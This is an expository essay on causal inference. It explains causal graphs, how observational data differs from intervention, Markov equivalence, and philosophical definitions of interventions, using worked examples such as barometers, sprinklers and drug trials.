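# Interventions and Causal Inference: What Manipulating Variables Reveals That Observing Them Cannot

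## Causal graphs, and the difference between seeing and setting a variable

A falling barometer needle is a good predictor of a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not bring one, because air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used this example in 1969, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* notes.

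Broadly, causal inference is the study of how to infer from records of what happened what would happen if someone acted. Statisticians have long relied on experiments for this, and Ronald Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (1935) is the classic account. Fisher's experimenter has to specify in advance which variable is the possible cause and which are the possible effects. The philosophers Frederick Eberhardt, Richard Scheines and Clark Glymour dropped that requirement and allowed that any variable might cause any other. They ask what each kind of experiment can reveal and how many experiments it takes to work out the whole causal structure.

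Causal graphs are diagrams of causes and effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014), traces their use to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921. From the 1980s on, Pearl did much to turn the diagrams into a general theory, as did Glymour, Scheines and their colleague Peter Spirtes.

### Variables, arrows and independence

A variable is anything that can take different values, such as air pressure, a person's income, or whether a patient took a drug. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly causes.

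Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the graph. Smoking is a direct cause of lung cancer in a graph that contains only those two variables, but in one that also includes damage to the lining of the airways, smoking may turn out to cause cancer through that damage. According to Eberhardt (2016), in *Introduction to the foundations of causal discovery*, drawing an arrow from X to Y means claiming that X would still affect Y even if an experimenter randomised every other variable in the graph. This explanation is circular, because manipulating a variable is itself a kind of causing. Scheines acknowledges the circularity in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, but aims to connect causation to probability in a way that fits scientific practice, which doesn't require defining causation in non-causal terms.

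A causal graph must include any common cause of two variables in it, but it can omit other causes. A graph of smoking and cancer can leave out asbestos, for example, but not a gene that disposes people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Such a common cause is called a confounder, and it makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other. Air pressure is the confounder of the barometer needle and the storm.

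Two variables, X and Y, are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. They are independent conditional on a third variable, Z, if the same holds among cases that share a value of Z. This is written P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z), where the vertical bar means "given". A barometer's needle and storms are dependent, but among days with exactly the same air pressure, the needle's position does not change the probability of a storm.

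### From arrows to probabilities

The causal Markov condition connects a causal graph to data. Under this condition, each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. Equivalently, and more usefully for calculation, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes.

Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, write this out for age (A), treatment (T) and health outcome (H). Suppose age affects who gets treated and how well people do, and the treatment itself does nothing. Then

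P(A, T, H) = P(A) × P(T | A) × P(H | A)

If the treatment also affects the outcome, only the last factor changes:

P(A, T, H) = P(A) × P(T | A) × P(H | A, T)

The second product holds for any three variables by the rules of probability, so a graph with all three arrows is consistent with any data. The first product is testable only because its graph is missing an arrow. It implies that among patients of the same age, those who took the treatment fare no better or worse than those who did not.

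One argument for accepting the condition is that anyone who trusts a randomised trial already relies on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) credits this argument to Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines. In such a trial, a coin flip decides who gets a drug, and if the people who got it recover more often, the researchers conclude that the drug works. That follows only if, whenever two variables are correlated, one causes the other or something causes both.

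The condition has exceptions. In quantum physics, measurements on certain pairs of distant particles are correlated in ways that no ordinary common cause can explain, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that the condition can fail for any truly random process. More often, it fails because a variable is badly chosen. If a weather diary records air pressure only as "high" or "low", the barometer needle will still help predict storms on the "low" days, because it shows how low the pressure is. Recording the pressure more precisely fixes this. Eberhardt knows of no case outside quantum mechanics where a better choice of variables would not help, which makes this the safest of the assumptions here.

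The others are shakier.

- Faithfulness is the assumption that independences in the data come from the graph's structure and not from influences that happen to cancel. Eberhardt's counterexample is a machine with a back-up generator. The grid powers the machine, but when the grid fails the generator starts, so the machine runs equally well either way and looks independent of the grid.
- Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no common cause of the measured variables has gone unmeasured. It fails for a school that has pupils' scores on four tests and no direct measure of the ability behind them.
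- The no-loops assumption, or acyclicity, is that no route along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. A thermostat breaks it, since the heater warms the room and the room's warmth switches off the heater.

Eberhardt and Scheines call causal sufficiency unrealistic in most cases, but they assume it because it greatly reduces the number of graphs an investigator has to consider. They also grant that feedback is common in nature, but leave it outside the scope of their paper. Scheines defends faithfulness by arguing that every science prefers explanations based on structure to explanations based on luck. That defence is fair where cancellation would be a coincidence, but weaker for the generator, which somebody installed so that the influences would cancel.

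### Chains, forks and colliders

Dependence travels through a graph in three small patterns, and a garden example in *Probabilistic Reasoning* (Pearl, 2019) contains all of them. The season affects whether the sprinkler is on and whether it rains. The sprinkler and the rain both wet the ground, which makes it slippery.

Rain → wet → slippery is a chain. Rain makes slippery ground more likely, but once we know the ground is wet, learning that it rained doesn't change the probability that it is slippery. Sprinkler ← season → rain is a fork, the same pattern as in the barometer example. Sprinkler use and rain are dependent because the season affects both, but they are independent within a single season.

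A collider, such as sprinkler → wet ← rain, behaves in the opposite way. Two independent causes become dependent once someone knows their common effect. Machinelearning's wiki page *Collider* credits Pearl with an example in which two fair coins are tossed and a bell rings if they match. The four possible results are equally likely, so knowing one coin doesn't help predict the other. A person in the next room who hears the bell knows that the coins are either both heads or both tails. If that person then learns that the first coin came up heads, the probability that the second is heads rises from one half to certainty. The coins become dependent for the listener because the bell rules out the results in which they differ, although neither coin affects the other.

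(With perfectly fair coins this is also a small failure of faithfulness. The bell rings half the time whichever way the first coin lands, so neither coin alone predicts the bell, though both cause it. Bias both coins a little and the oddity goes away.)

*Graphical Causal Models*, a chapter of statistics teaching notes, illustrates this effect with an example about students. A heavy workload this term reduces the effort a student puts into a statistics course. Enjoying statistics increases that effort, and it also improved the student's work in last term's course. Among students putting in the same effort now, those with heavier workloads probably enjoy the subject more, since otherwise they would be putting in less effort. They therefore probably got better grades last term. Among these students, this term's workload predicts last term's grade, even though increasing the workload now could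 not change that grade.

In both chains and forks, the two end variables are dependent but become independent given the middle one. In a collider, the ends are independent but become dependent given the middle one. An observer can therefore sometimes tell which way arrows point without intervening, but often several graphs imply exactly the same independences and so belong to the same Markov equivalence class.

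### Seeing and setting

The barometer example involves two different probabilities, and ordinary notation can express only one of them. P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability that Y has the value y in cases where we see that X is x. Pearl introduced the notation P(Y = y | do(X = x)) for the probability that Y has the value y when someone sets X to x from outside. *Graphical Causal Models* explains that seeing picks out part of the existing population, along with whatever else is typical of that part, while setting produces a new population.

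Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who has just turned it on can infer neither.

To calculate with do, take the graph and erase every arrow into the variable being set. In the product, that variable's own factor drops out. For the working treatment above,

P(A, H | do(T = t)) = P(A) × P(H | A, T = t)

The factor P(T | A) is gone because age no longer affects who gets treated. The other factors stay the same, which rests on the substantive assumption that intervening on one mechanism does not change the others.

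Adding up over ages gives the chance of each outcome, and here seeing and setting can be put side by side:

Seeing: P(H | T = t) = Σ P(H | A = a, T = t) × P(A = a | T = t)

Setting: P(H | do(T = t)) = Σ P(H | A = a, T = t) × P(A = a)

Observing a treatment and setting it both average outcomes across age groups, and only the weights differ. If mostly old people take the drug, the average among people observed taking it is weighted toward the old, while setting the treatment averages over everyone.

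The difference can be large. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Causal Models* describes Cheryl, who occasionally has a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to get a migraine, but bananas have no effect on migraines. She is deficient on 20% of days. On those days she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of getting a migraine. On other days each chance is 10%.

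Over 100 days, Cheryl eats a banana on 18 of the 20 bad days and 8 of the 80 good ones. Since 18 of the 26 banana days are bad, the chance of a migraine on a banana day is about 65%, compared with about 12% on other days. Avoiding bananas would not reduce her migraines, despite this difference. If she decides whether to eat one by a rule unrelated to the kind of day, about 20% of her banana days will be bad, the same as for days overall. Because the chance of a migraine is 90% on a bad day and 10% on a good one, her overall chance is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, whether or not she eats a banana.

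### Finding the graph and computing an effect

Every quantity on the right-hand side of the setting formula can come from records of patients who were not part of an experiment. So someone who already has the graph can often work out the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Pearl shows that measuring the direct causes of the variable to be set is enough, and that other variables can sometimes be used in their place. For example, one can find the effect of the sprinkler on slipperiness without knowing the season by averaging over rain instead.

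Which variables to average over depends on the graph, though, and an error in the graph won't show up in the arithmetic. In another example from *Graphical Causal Models*, smoking stains the teeth and, through tar in the lungs, causes cancer. Asbestos also causes cancer but has no effect on teeth. An analyst who relates tooth colour to asbestos exposure while controlling for cancer will still find a connection, and with enough data it will be statistically significant. Controlling for cancer creates this dependence because cancer is a collider, a common effect of smoking and asbestos. Controlling for age was right in the drug example, and controlling for cancer is wrong here, only because the arrows point in different directions.

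Finding the causal graph and using it to work out the size of an effect are separate tasks, though people often conflate them. Eberhardt calls the first causal discovery and reserves "causal inference", in a narrow sense, for the second. Both come after statistics, which infers the underlying probabilities from a finite sample. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, make much the same division but call the tasks causal learning and causal reasoning. Eberhardt, Scheines and Glymour's results on experiments belong to discovery. They assume the statistical step is done, so that each experiment returns the true independences rather than an estimate from a sample.

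Peters and colleagues give a deliberately simplified example of why more data alone is not enough for causal discovery. Two genes are each strongly correlated with a bodily trait, and their data look alike: when either gene's activity is around 6, the trait usually measures between 12 and 16. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with the trait, possibly a third gene. Deleting a gene sets its activity to zero. Deleting gene A changes the trait drastically, but deleting gene B does not change it. Before the deletions, no number of further measurements of gene activity and the trait could have distinguished the two genes.

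## What observation leaves undecided

The problem of the two genes already arises with two variables that have two values each. Suppose X and Y are each either 0 or 1, and a very long run of records gives these proportions:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

X and Y agree 80% of the time. At least three mechanisms would produce exactly this table.

- X causes Y. A fair coin decides X, and Y then takes the same value as X with probability 80%. Both are 0 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, X is 0 and Y is 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the other two cells follow in the same way.
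- Y causes X. A fair coin decides Y, and X matches it with probability 80%. The arithmetic is the same with the letters swapped.
- Neither causes the other. A fair coin decides a hidden variable L. X copies L exactly, and Y matches L with probability 80%. Since X always equals L, Y also matches X 80% of the time.

A larger sample does not help distinguish the three models. All three give any single record the same probability, so they also give any set of records the same probability, and the data should not change the odds someone gave the models beforehand. More data only gives more precise estimates of the four numbers in the table, which are the same in all three models. The models differ only in what happens when someone sets X or Y from outside.

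The table does not need to be symmetrical for this to hold. By the rules of probability, P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y), so we can use the probabilities in a model where X causes Y to calculate those for a model where Y causes X. In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) use this identity to show that reversing arrows can leave a model's predictions unchanged.

Selection can also produce the table. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, give the example of a mechanic who sees only cars that won't start. Flat batteries and broken starter motors are presumably unrelated among cars in general, but they are dependent in the mechanic's records because failure to start is a collider. Similarly, two unrelated fair coins would give the 80% table if someone recorded every matching pair and only a quarter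 of the others.

### Three variables and the equivalence theorem

An observer who also measures a third variable can compare cases in which that variable has the same value, and this is sometimes enough to find the direction of a causal link.

In a chain of three binary variables, A → B → C, suppose a fair coin decides A, B matches A 80% of the time, and C matches B 80% of the time. A and C agree when B matches both of them or neither, which has probability 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. In the fork A ← B → C, suppose a fair coin decides B, and A and C each match it 80% of the time. All eight combinations of values then have the same probabilities as in the chain. The probabilities are also the same for the reversed chain, A ← B ← C, if a fair coin decides C and each later variable matches the one before it 80% of the time. In all three structures, A and C are dependent but become independent given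 B.

In the collider A → B ← C, by contrast, A and C are independent but become dependent given B. Suppose A and C are separate fair coins. When they agree, B takes their shared value, and when they differ, B takes the value of one of them at random. B then matches each coin 75% of the time, while A and C match each other only half the time. But among cases where B is 1, A must be 1 whenever C is 0.

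Verma and Pearl's theorem extends this to graphs of any size. Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independences, if and only if they meet two conditions:

- they have arrows between the same pairs of variables, whichever way the arrows point
- they have the same unshielded colliders, where an unshielded collider is a variable with two direct causes that have no arrow between them.

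The theorem rests on two facts. If an arrow joins two variables, the graph implies no independence between them, whatever else an observer holds fixed. If no arrow joins them, holding fixed the direct causes of both makes them independent. So the independences determine which pairs are joined by arrows. Now suppose arrows join B to both A and C, but no arrow joins A and C. Then B is a collider exactly when no comparison that holds B fixed makes A and C independent.

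These facts would let someone recover most of the garden example from the previous section using only records of the season, the sprinkler, rain, wet ground and slippery ground, without knowing how any of them work. Sprinkler use and rain are independent within a season, so there is no arrow between them. They become dependent again when we compare only days in the same season with equally wet ground, so wet ground is a collider: sprinkler → wet ← rain. The arrow between wet and slippery must then point towards slippery. If it pointed the other way, wet ground would also be a collider between the sprinkler and slipperiness, which does not fit the records.

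The directions of the two arrows at the season are still undecided. The season might affect both the sprinkler and the rain, but the independences would be the same if the sprinkler affected the season, which then affected the rain, or if the rain affected the season, which then affected the sprinkler. We can rule out the last two only because we already know that neither sprinklers nor rain change the season.

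Three variables allow 25 causal graphs. Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, count 11 equivalence classes among them, which break down as follows:

| Arrows in the graph | Graphs | Classes | Graphs in each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Two | 12 | 6 | 3 in three classes (chains and forks), 1 in the other three (colliders) |
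| Three | 6 | 1 | 6 |

So even perfect knowledge of the independences identifies the graph uniquely in only four of 25 cases: the graph with no arrows and the three colliders.

The worst case is a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables. Such a graph implies no independences, and it can't contain an unshielded collider because any two causes of a variable are themselves joined by an arrow. Any ordering of the variables, with arrows running from earlier to later, gives a graph in the same class. With three variables there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orderings, and with ten there are 3,628,800. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) therefore uses this kind of graph to work out how many experiments an investigator might need.

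Most classes are much smaller. For ten variables, Gillispie and Perlman found an average of about 3.7 graphs per class. Their figures imply that about 7% of ten-variable graphs are alone in their class. These numbers give every possible graph equal weight, but there's no particular reason to think real systems are spread evenly over the possibilities.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that, without added assumptions, the full probability distribution reveals no more about causation than its independences alone.

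They sort questions into three layers, which Pearl had called seeing, doing and imagining. The first two correspond to seeing and setting in the previous section. Imagining covers questions such as whether a particular patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. The answers at one layer almost never determine the answers at the layer above, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem.

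The theorem concerns structural causal models, in which an equation computes each variable from its direct causes and unmeasured background factors. "Almost never" means that a model drawn at random, from any smooth distribution over the possible models, has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions still exist. In one of them, a fair coin decides X, and Y always equals X, so experiments on that system would settle even the questions about what would have happened otherwise.

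The "almost" is needed only for the step from doing to imagining. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because for every model there is another with exactly the same observational probabilities but different experimental results. If some of the variables are dependent, the other model can be one in which a single hidden factor drives all the measured variables and they do not affect each other, as with L above. If all the variables are independent, the other model has an effect that does not show up in the observational probabilities.

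Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of such a hidden effect, adapted here to medicine. Two unmeasured traits each occur in half of patients, independently of each other. Patients with the first trait recover with or without treatment. Among the rest, treatment works only for those with the second trait. But the treatment goes to patients with both traits or neither, so it never reaches anyone it would help. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. Treatment and recovery look unrelated, yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

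This result applies to someone who has the probabilities and no other information. Bareinboim and colleagues caution that it does not prove causal inference from observation impossible in general. Assuming causal sufficiency rules out the single hidden factor, and assuming faithfulness rules out the treatment that never reaches the right patients.

### How secure are the colliders?

Unshielded colliders are the best case for learning direction from independences, and they depend on both of those assumptions.

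Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, show what can go wrong without faithfulness. A simple version of their example has these equations, where N₁ and N₂ are independent noise terms:

Y = X + N₁

Z = Y − X + N₂

Raising X by one unit raises Z by one unit through Y and lowers it by one unit directly. The two effects cancel, so X and Z are independent. If X and the noise are normally distributed, a collider X → Y ← Z with suitable parameters produces the same joint distribution. An observer who relies on faithfulness will wrongly pick the collider.

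One defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, is that exact cancellations have measure zero in linear models. That means a perfect cancellation would have probability zero if the strengths of the effects were drawn at random from a smooth distribution. Like Scheines's defence, this one does not cover systems such as the back-up generator.

Hidden common causes also limit what an observer can infer from a collider. If one hidden factor causes both X and Y, and another causes both Y and Z, the independences are the same as for X → Y ← Z. An observer who allows for hidden causes can therefore conclude only that Y causes neither X nor Z.

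### Direction from the shape of the noise

Some stronger assumptions about how causes produce their effects can orient every arrow. For example, a player in a board game rolls a die to choose a starting square, X, then rolls again and moves forward that many squares to a finishing square, Y. Someone who has only a list of both squares from many games wants to know which one affects the other.

Whatever the starting square X, the difference Y − X is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, so Y equals X plus noise that is independent of X. The reverse is impossible: X cannot be written as a function of Y plus noise that is independent of Y, because the spread of the noise would depend on the finishing square Y. If the player finishes on square 2, the starting square must have been 1. If the player finishes on square 7, it could have been any of the six.

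An observer who assumes that an effect equals a function of its cause plus independent noise can therefore work out from the list alone that X affects Y. Without that assumption, the observer couldn't rule out a contrived reverse model that fits the list perfectly. In that model, something picks the finishing square first and then picks a starting square by odds that depend on the finishing square.

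Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, showed that a similar asymmetry can reveal the whole graph for any number of continuous variables. They assume that:

- each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise
- the graph has no loops
- there are no hidden common causes
- the noise terms are independent of each other and do not follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

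They do not need faithfulness. Under their assumptions, every measured variable is a mixture of the independent noise terms. A statistical technique called independent component analysis can separate these terms, and only one way of matching them to the variables is consistent with a graph that has no loops.

If X and the noise are both normally distributed, the fit of a linear model can't be used to tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X. The spread of X is the same at every value of Y, and the model fits equally well in both directions. All the information is in the variances and correlations, and the correlation of X with Y is the same as that of Y with X.

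Curved relationships can also reveal the causal direction. Peters, Mooij and colleagues' 2013 paper extends the approach to many variables with nonlinear effects, where the noise may even be Gaussian. *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2009) covers discrete variables like the squares on the board. Both results have exceptions, including the 80% table, where each variable equals the other with a 20% chance of a flip, and the flip is independent of the starting variable in either direction.

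It is unclear how often real causes work like this. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) accepts that additive noise is natural when the variation comes from measurement error in an otherwise exact relationship, but calls it "a very substantive assumption" about causes in general. Without claiming that nature is simple, Peters and colleagues argue in *Elements of Causal Inference* that if a simple model fits in only one direction, that direction is more likely to be the causal one. What determines the cause usually has nothing to do with how the cause produces its effect, so it would take a coincidence for the two to produce a simple model from effect to cause.

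Evidence that these methods can infer causal direction from real data is modest. Mooij and colleagues collected 100 pairs of variables whose causal direction they considered clear, such as the altitude of a weather station and its average temperature. One of the best methods, based on additive noise, identified the right direction for 63% of pairs (±10 points), compared with 50% for guessing. The task was also easier than most real ones, because the only options were X causing Y and Y causing X. Mooij and colleagues do not claim that such methods can distinguish a cause from a confounder.

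An analyst can sometimes discover that the assumptions are false, for instance when the estimated noise terms are dependent. But Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that observational data can never fully confirm these assumptions, and that verifying a causal model takes controlled experiments.

### What time order adds

Knowing which variable came first is a more familiar way to find the causal direction. According to a theorem of Pearl's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, the probabilities determine the whole graph if the order of the variables in time is known, no common causes are hidden, and every combination of values has some chance of occurring. The theorem assumes the causal Markov condition but replaces faithfulness with a weaker condition called minimality, which requires that no arrow be superfluous.

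To find a variable's direct causes, we start with all earlier variables and discard any that make no difference to its probabilities once the rest are given. This works even when the graph has an arrow between every pair of variables and therefore implies no independences.

The difficult requirement is that no common causes are hidden. If X came before Y in the 80% table, Y did not cause X, but the hidden variable L could still explain the association. For example, a barometer needle falls before a storm arrives but doesn't cause it.

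Time order can occasionally reveal a hidden cause. Verma and Pearl consider a case where every graph that fits the data has an arrow from *a* to *b*, but *b* happened first. If causes come before their effects, none of those graphs can be right, and an unmeasured common cause of *a* and *b* would explain the conflict.

### Working from a known graph

Calculating an effect from a known graph, as in the previous section, can work even when a confounder is unmeasured. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a disease to which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance that nobody measures. Most resistant patients have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the others. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the rest.

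Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did.

Resistance is the confounder, and there are no records of it. But it affects who gets the drug only through blood pressure, which doctors do record. So the setting formula from the previous section works here with blood pressure in place of age. About 24% of patients have high blood pressure, and all of those who take the drug survive. Of the other 76%, only about 1.6% of those who take it survive. This gives

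P(survive | do(drug)) = 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

which is the correct answer, from observational records alone.

Pearl's back-door criterion is a general test for when this works. The variables to hold fixed must not be effects of the treatment, and they must block every route between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Blood pressure meets the criterion because the only such route runs from the drug back through blood pressure to resistance and on to survival.

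The do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in 1995, handles more complicated cases. It consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do:

1. Add or drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome.
2. Replace an intervention with an observation, or the reverse, when the two would have the same consequences for the outcome.
3. Add or drop an intervention that has no effect on the outcome.

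The graph determines when each rule applies. If the rules can eliminate every *do* from an expression, the resulting formula can be computed from observational data. The calculus is also complete, meaning that if the rules cannot eliminate every *do*, no other method can calculate the effect from the same graph and observations without further assumptions. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) extends complete methods to questions at all three layers.

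Without the blood pressure records, the drug example becomes one of the cases where observation can't determine the effect. The graph would show that the drug may affect survival and that something hidden affects both who takes the drug and who survives. This is compatible with the drug being helpful, harmful or useless.

Independences usually narrow the graph down only to an equivalence class, but that is sometimes enough to predict the effect of an intervention. The three graphs that remain possible for the garden all have an arrow from wet ground to slippery ground and no common cause of the two. Wetting the ground would therefore increase the chance that it is slippery by the same amount in all three, even though they differ in the direction of the arrows connected to the season.

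### What an observer has to assume

Whether observation can reveal a causal structure therefore depends on the observer's assumptions. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) describe the field as requiring assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. An observer who assumes the causal Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency can use independences among variables to identify an equivalence class of graphs. Choosing one graph within that class requires further information or assumptions, such as the order of events or the form of the noise.

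We can conclude from the 80% table that X causes Y only if we also know that Y did not cause X, that nothing else causes both, and that nobody selected the records in a way that depends on both. If all three are true, an experiment would also find 80% agreement. Someone who set each value of X by tossing a coin would know the first two from the procedure itself. In natural experiments, circumstances set X almost as randomly as a coin toss would.

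## What makes a manipulation an intervention

A coin toss is a trustworthy way to set X, but people also set variables for their own reasons, as when a doctor writes a prescription or a parent picks a school. Some of these acts reveal what a variable causes, while others are as misleading as passive observation. Philosophers worked out the difference by starting with the simpler idea that a cause is a means of getting its effect, then finding cases where that idea fails.

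### Causes as means to ends

In 1955 the philosopher Douglas Gasking compared causal claims to recipes. Iron glows as soon as it is hot enough, so time order cannot show whether the heat or the glowing is the cause. Gasking concluded that heat is the cause because people can make iron glow by putting it on a fire, which is their all-purpose way of making things hot, and they have no all-purpose way of making things glow.

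In *Taking Control*, Strandin (2020) puts Gasking's conditions into logical notation and finds that they rule out causal chains. Under these conditions, a cause must have an all-purpose technique for producing it and an effect must have none, so nothing could be both the effect of one thing and the cause of another.

Later agency theories of causation still referred to an agent but no longer to techniques. Georg Henrik von Wright developed one in 1971. In Peter Menzies and Huw Price's 1993 version, an event A causes a distinct event B if a free agent could effectively bring about B by bringing about A. "Effectively" means that B is more probable if the agent freely chooses A than otherwise.

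This seems to deal with the barometer case, since Menzies and Price expected the correlation between needle and storms to disappear once someone moved the needle at will. Their theory also seemed to explain causation in terms of something more familiar, the experience of bringing about one thing by doing another, which everyone has had since childhood.

### When a free act misleads

*Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses two counterexamples to show that acting freely is not enough to make a manipulation an intervention.

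Suppose an experimenter checks the air pressure each morning and sets a barometer needle to match. If storms follow on 80% of days with low pressure and 10% of other days, they will also follow on 80% of the days when she sets the needle low and 10% of the days when she sets it high. She chooses the setting freely and the needle doesn't affect the weather, but the correlation is as strong as if she had only read the barometer. If she had set the needle by tossing a coin each morning, the correlation would have disappeared.

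It isn't enough to require that the act be uncorrelated with other causes of the outcome, as the other counterexample shows. A doctor tosses a coin to decide which patients will get a drug that has no effect on their illness. Those who get it expect to recover, and the expectation helps. Suppose 40% of them recover, compared with 30% of the rest. The coin toss was unrelated to how ill the patients were, but giving the drug raised the recovery rate through patients' expectations, not through the drug itself.

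Ordinary choices often fail as interventions for the same reason as the experimenter's. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, gives the example of parents deciding whether to send a child to an expensive school. Wealthy parents are more likely to choose one, and a wealthy home also improves exam results directly. Comparing the results of children whose parents chose differently would therefore exaggerate the schools' effect, even if the parents chose freely.

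Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, accepts that not every free act qualifies as an intervention, but doesn't think this refutes the agency view. People start by trusting how colours look to them, then learn to correct for odd lighting. Price thinks they similarly treat their own actions as a usually reliable guide to causes that sometimes needs correcting. Woodward's definition of an intervention is an answer to the remaining question of when to correct.

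### Woodward's four conditions

Woodward gave the definition in *Making Things Happen* (2003). It concerns a variable I, such as a coin toss, that someone might use to find out whether X causes Y. Baumgartner and Drouet, in *Identifying intervention variables*, reproduce his conditions, which in plainer words are:

1. I causes X.
2. For some values of I, X stops depending on its other causes and depends only on I.
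3. Every route along the arrows from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route that does not go through X.

If all four conditions hold, an intervention on X with respect to Y occurs when the variable I takes one of the values in condition 2 and so fixes X.

The experimenter with the barometer satisfies conditions 1 to 3. Her finger moves the needle, the needle stays where she puts it whatever the air pressure, and her finger could affect the weather only through the needle. She breaks condition 4 because where she puts the needle depends on air pressure, which causes storms independently of the needle.

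The doctor's coin satisfies condition 4 but breaks condition 3, because it affects recovery through the patients' expectations as well as through the drug. If the other patients got a dummy pill and nobody could tell the pills apart, expectations would be the same in both groups and the coin would satisfy all four conditions.

Condition 1 would fail if all the patients threw their pills away. Condition 2 would fail if the doctor used the coin only to decide which patients to advise to take the drug, because their other reasons for taking it would still affect whether they did. Eberhardt and Scheines call this kind of manipulation parametric, or soft. They call a manipulation structural if it removes the influence of all other causes on its target.

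The same act can be an intervention with respect to one effect and not another. Suppose a doctor flips a coin to decide who gets a drug, but patients know whether they got it. Their expectations could affect their recovery, so the doctor can't tell whether the drug itself helps them recover. The doctor could still learn whether the drug turns their urine orange, as some drugs do, because expectations don't affect urine color.

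Woodward then uses interventions to define causation. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probabilities. If X affects Y by two routes that cancel, the definition also requires holding other variables fixed, each by a separate intervention.

### Other definitions

Pearl defines an intervention as the operation written do(X = x), which replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the model's other equations unchanged. The experimenter's act doesn't fit this definition because her decision, and therefore the needle's position, still depends on the air pressure. The doctor's act doesn't fit it either, because it changes what patients expect as well as whether they take the drug.

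Pearl's version needs no variable I and no account of how X got its value, which makes it convenient for calculation. Woodward's conditions are more useful for judging a particular event, such as an actual trial, because they list what could have gone wrong with it.

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines add a policy variable to the graph to represent the experimenter's decision. Nothing else in the graph causes it, and it directly affects only the variables the experimenter manipulates. Switching it on gives those variables a new probability distribution. It doesn't have to fix them at a single value, so the definition covers a trial that assigns treatment by coin flip. Their definition applies to the whole graph, whereas Woodward's applies to one cause and one effect at a time.

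The definitions might also differ over a manipulation that the outcome prompts, such as a doctor giving a drug to patients who are already getting better. Baumgartner and Drouet leave open whether this should count as an intervention, but read Woodward's wording as permitting it. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines exclude it, because nothing in the graph can cause a policy variable. In practice, Woodward's condition 4 will usually exclude it too, because the other causes of those patients' recovery are correlated with the doctor's decision.

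### The circularity objection

These definitions have the circularity that Scheines acknowledged. Woodward defines causation by what happens under interventions, but his conditions for an intervention refer to what I causes, by which routes, and what else causes Y.

Menzies and Price thought they could avoid this circularity. On their account, people learn what it is to bring something about by doing it, much as they learn what "red" means by being shown red things, so they need no earlier idea of causation. But a definition that excludes the experimenter and the doctor has to mention side routes and other causes, and the experience of acting freely does not supply those ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that critics had, if anything, understated the circularity. An intervention has to do more than cause X to change, and its other conditions are causal too.

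Woodward replies that the circularity is harmless, because the causal knowledge needed to identify an intervention is different from the causal knowledge gained by using it. To count the coin toss as an intervention, a doctor has to know that it decides who gets the drug, that it affects recovery in no other way, and that it is unrelated to the patients' health. None of this implies anything about whether the drug works. Pearl's definition is more vulnerable to the objection, because the mechanisms that an intervention must leave unchanged include any mechanism from X to Y.

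This makes the definition informative as an account of what causal claims mean, without reducing causation to anything else. Rival theories reject some of its consequences. On Woodward's account, a gardener's failure to water a plant caused its death if an intervention that got the plant watered would have saved it. On theories that require a physical process to carry energy from cause to effect, a failure to act cannot cause anything.

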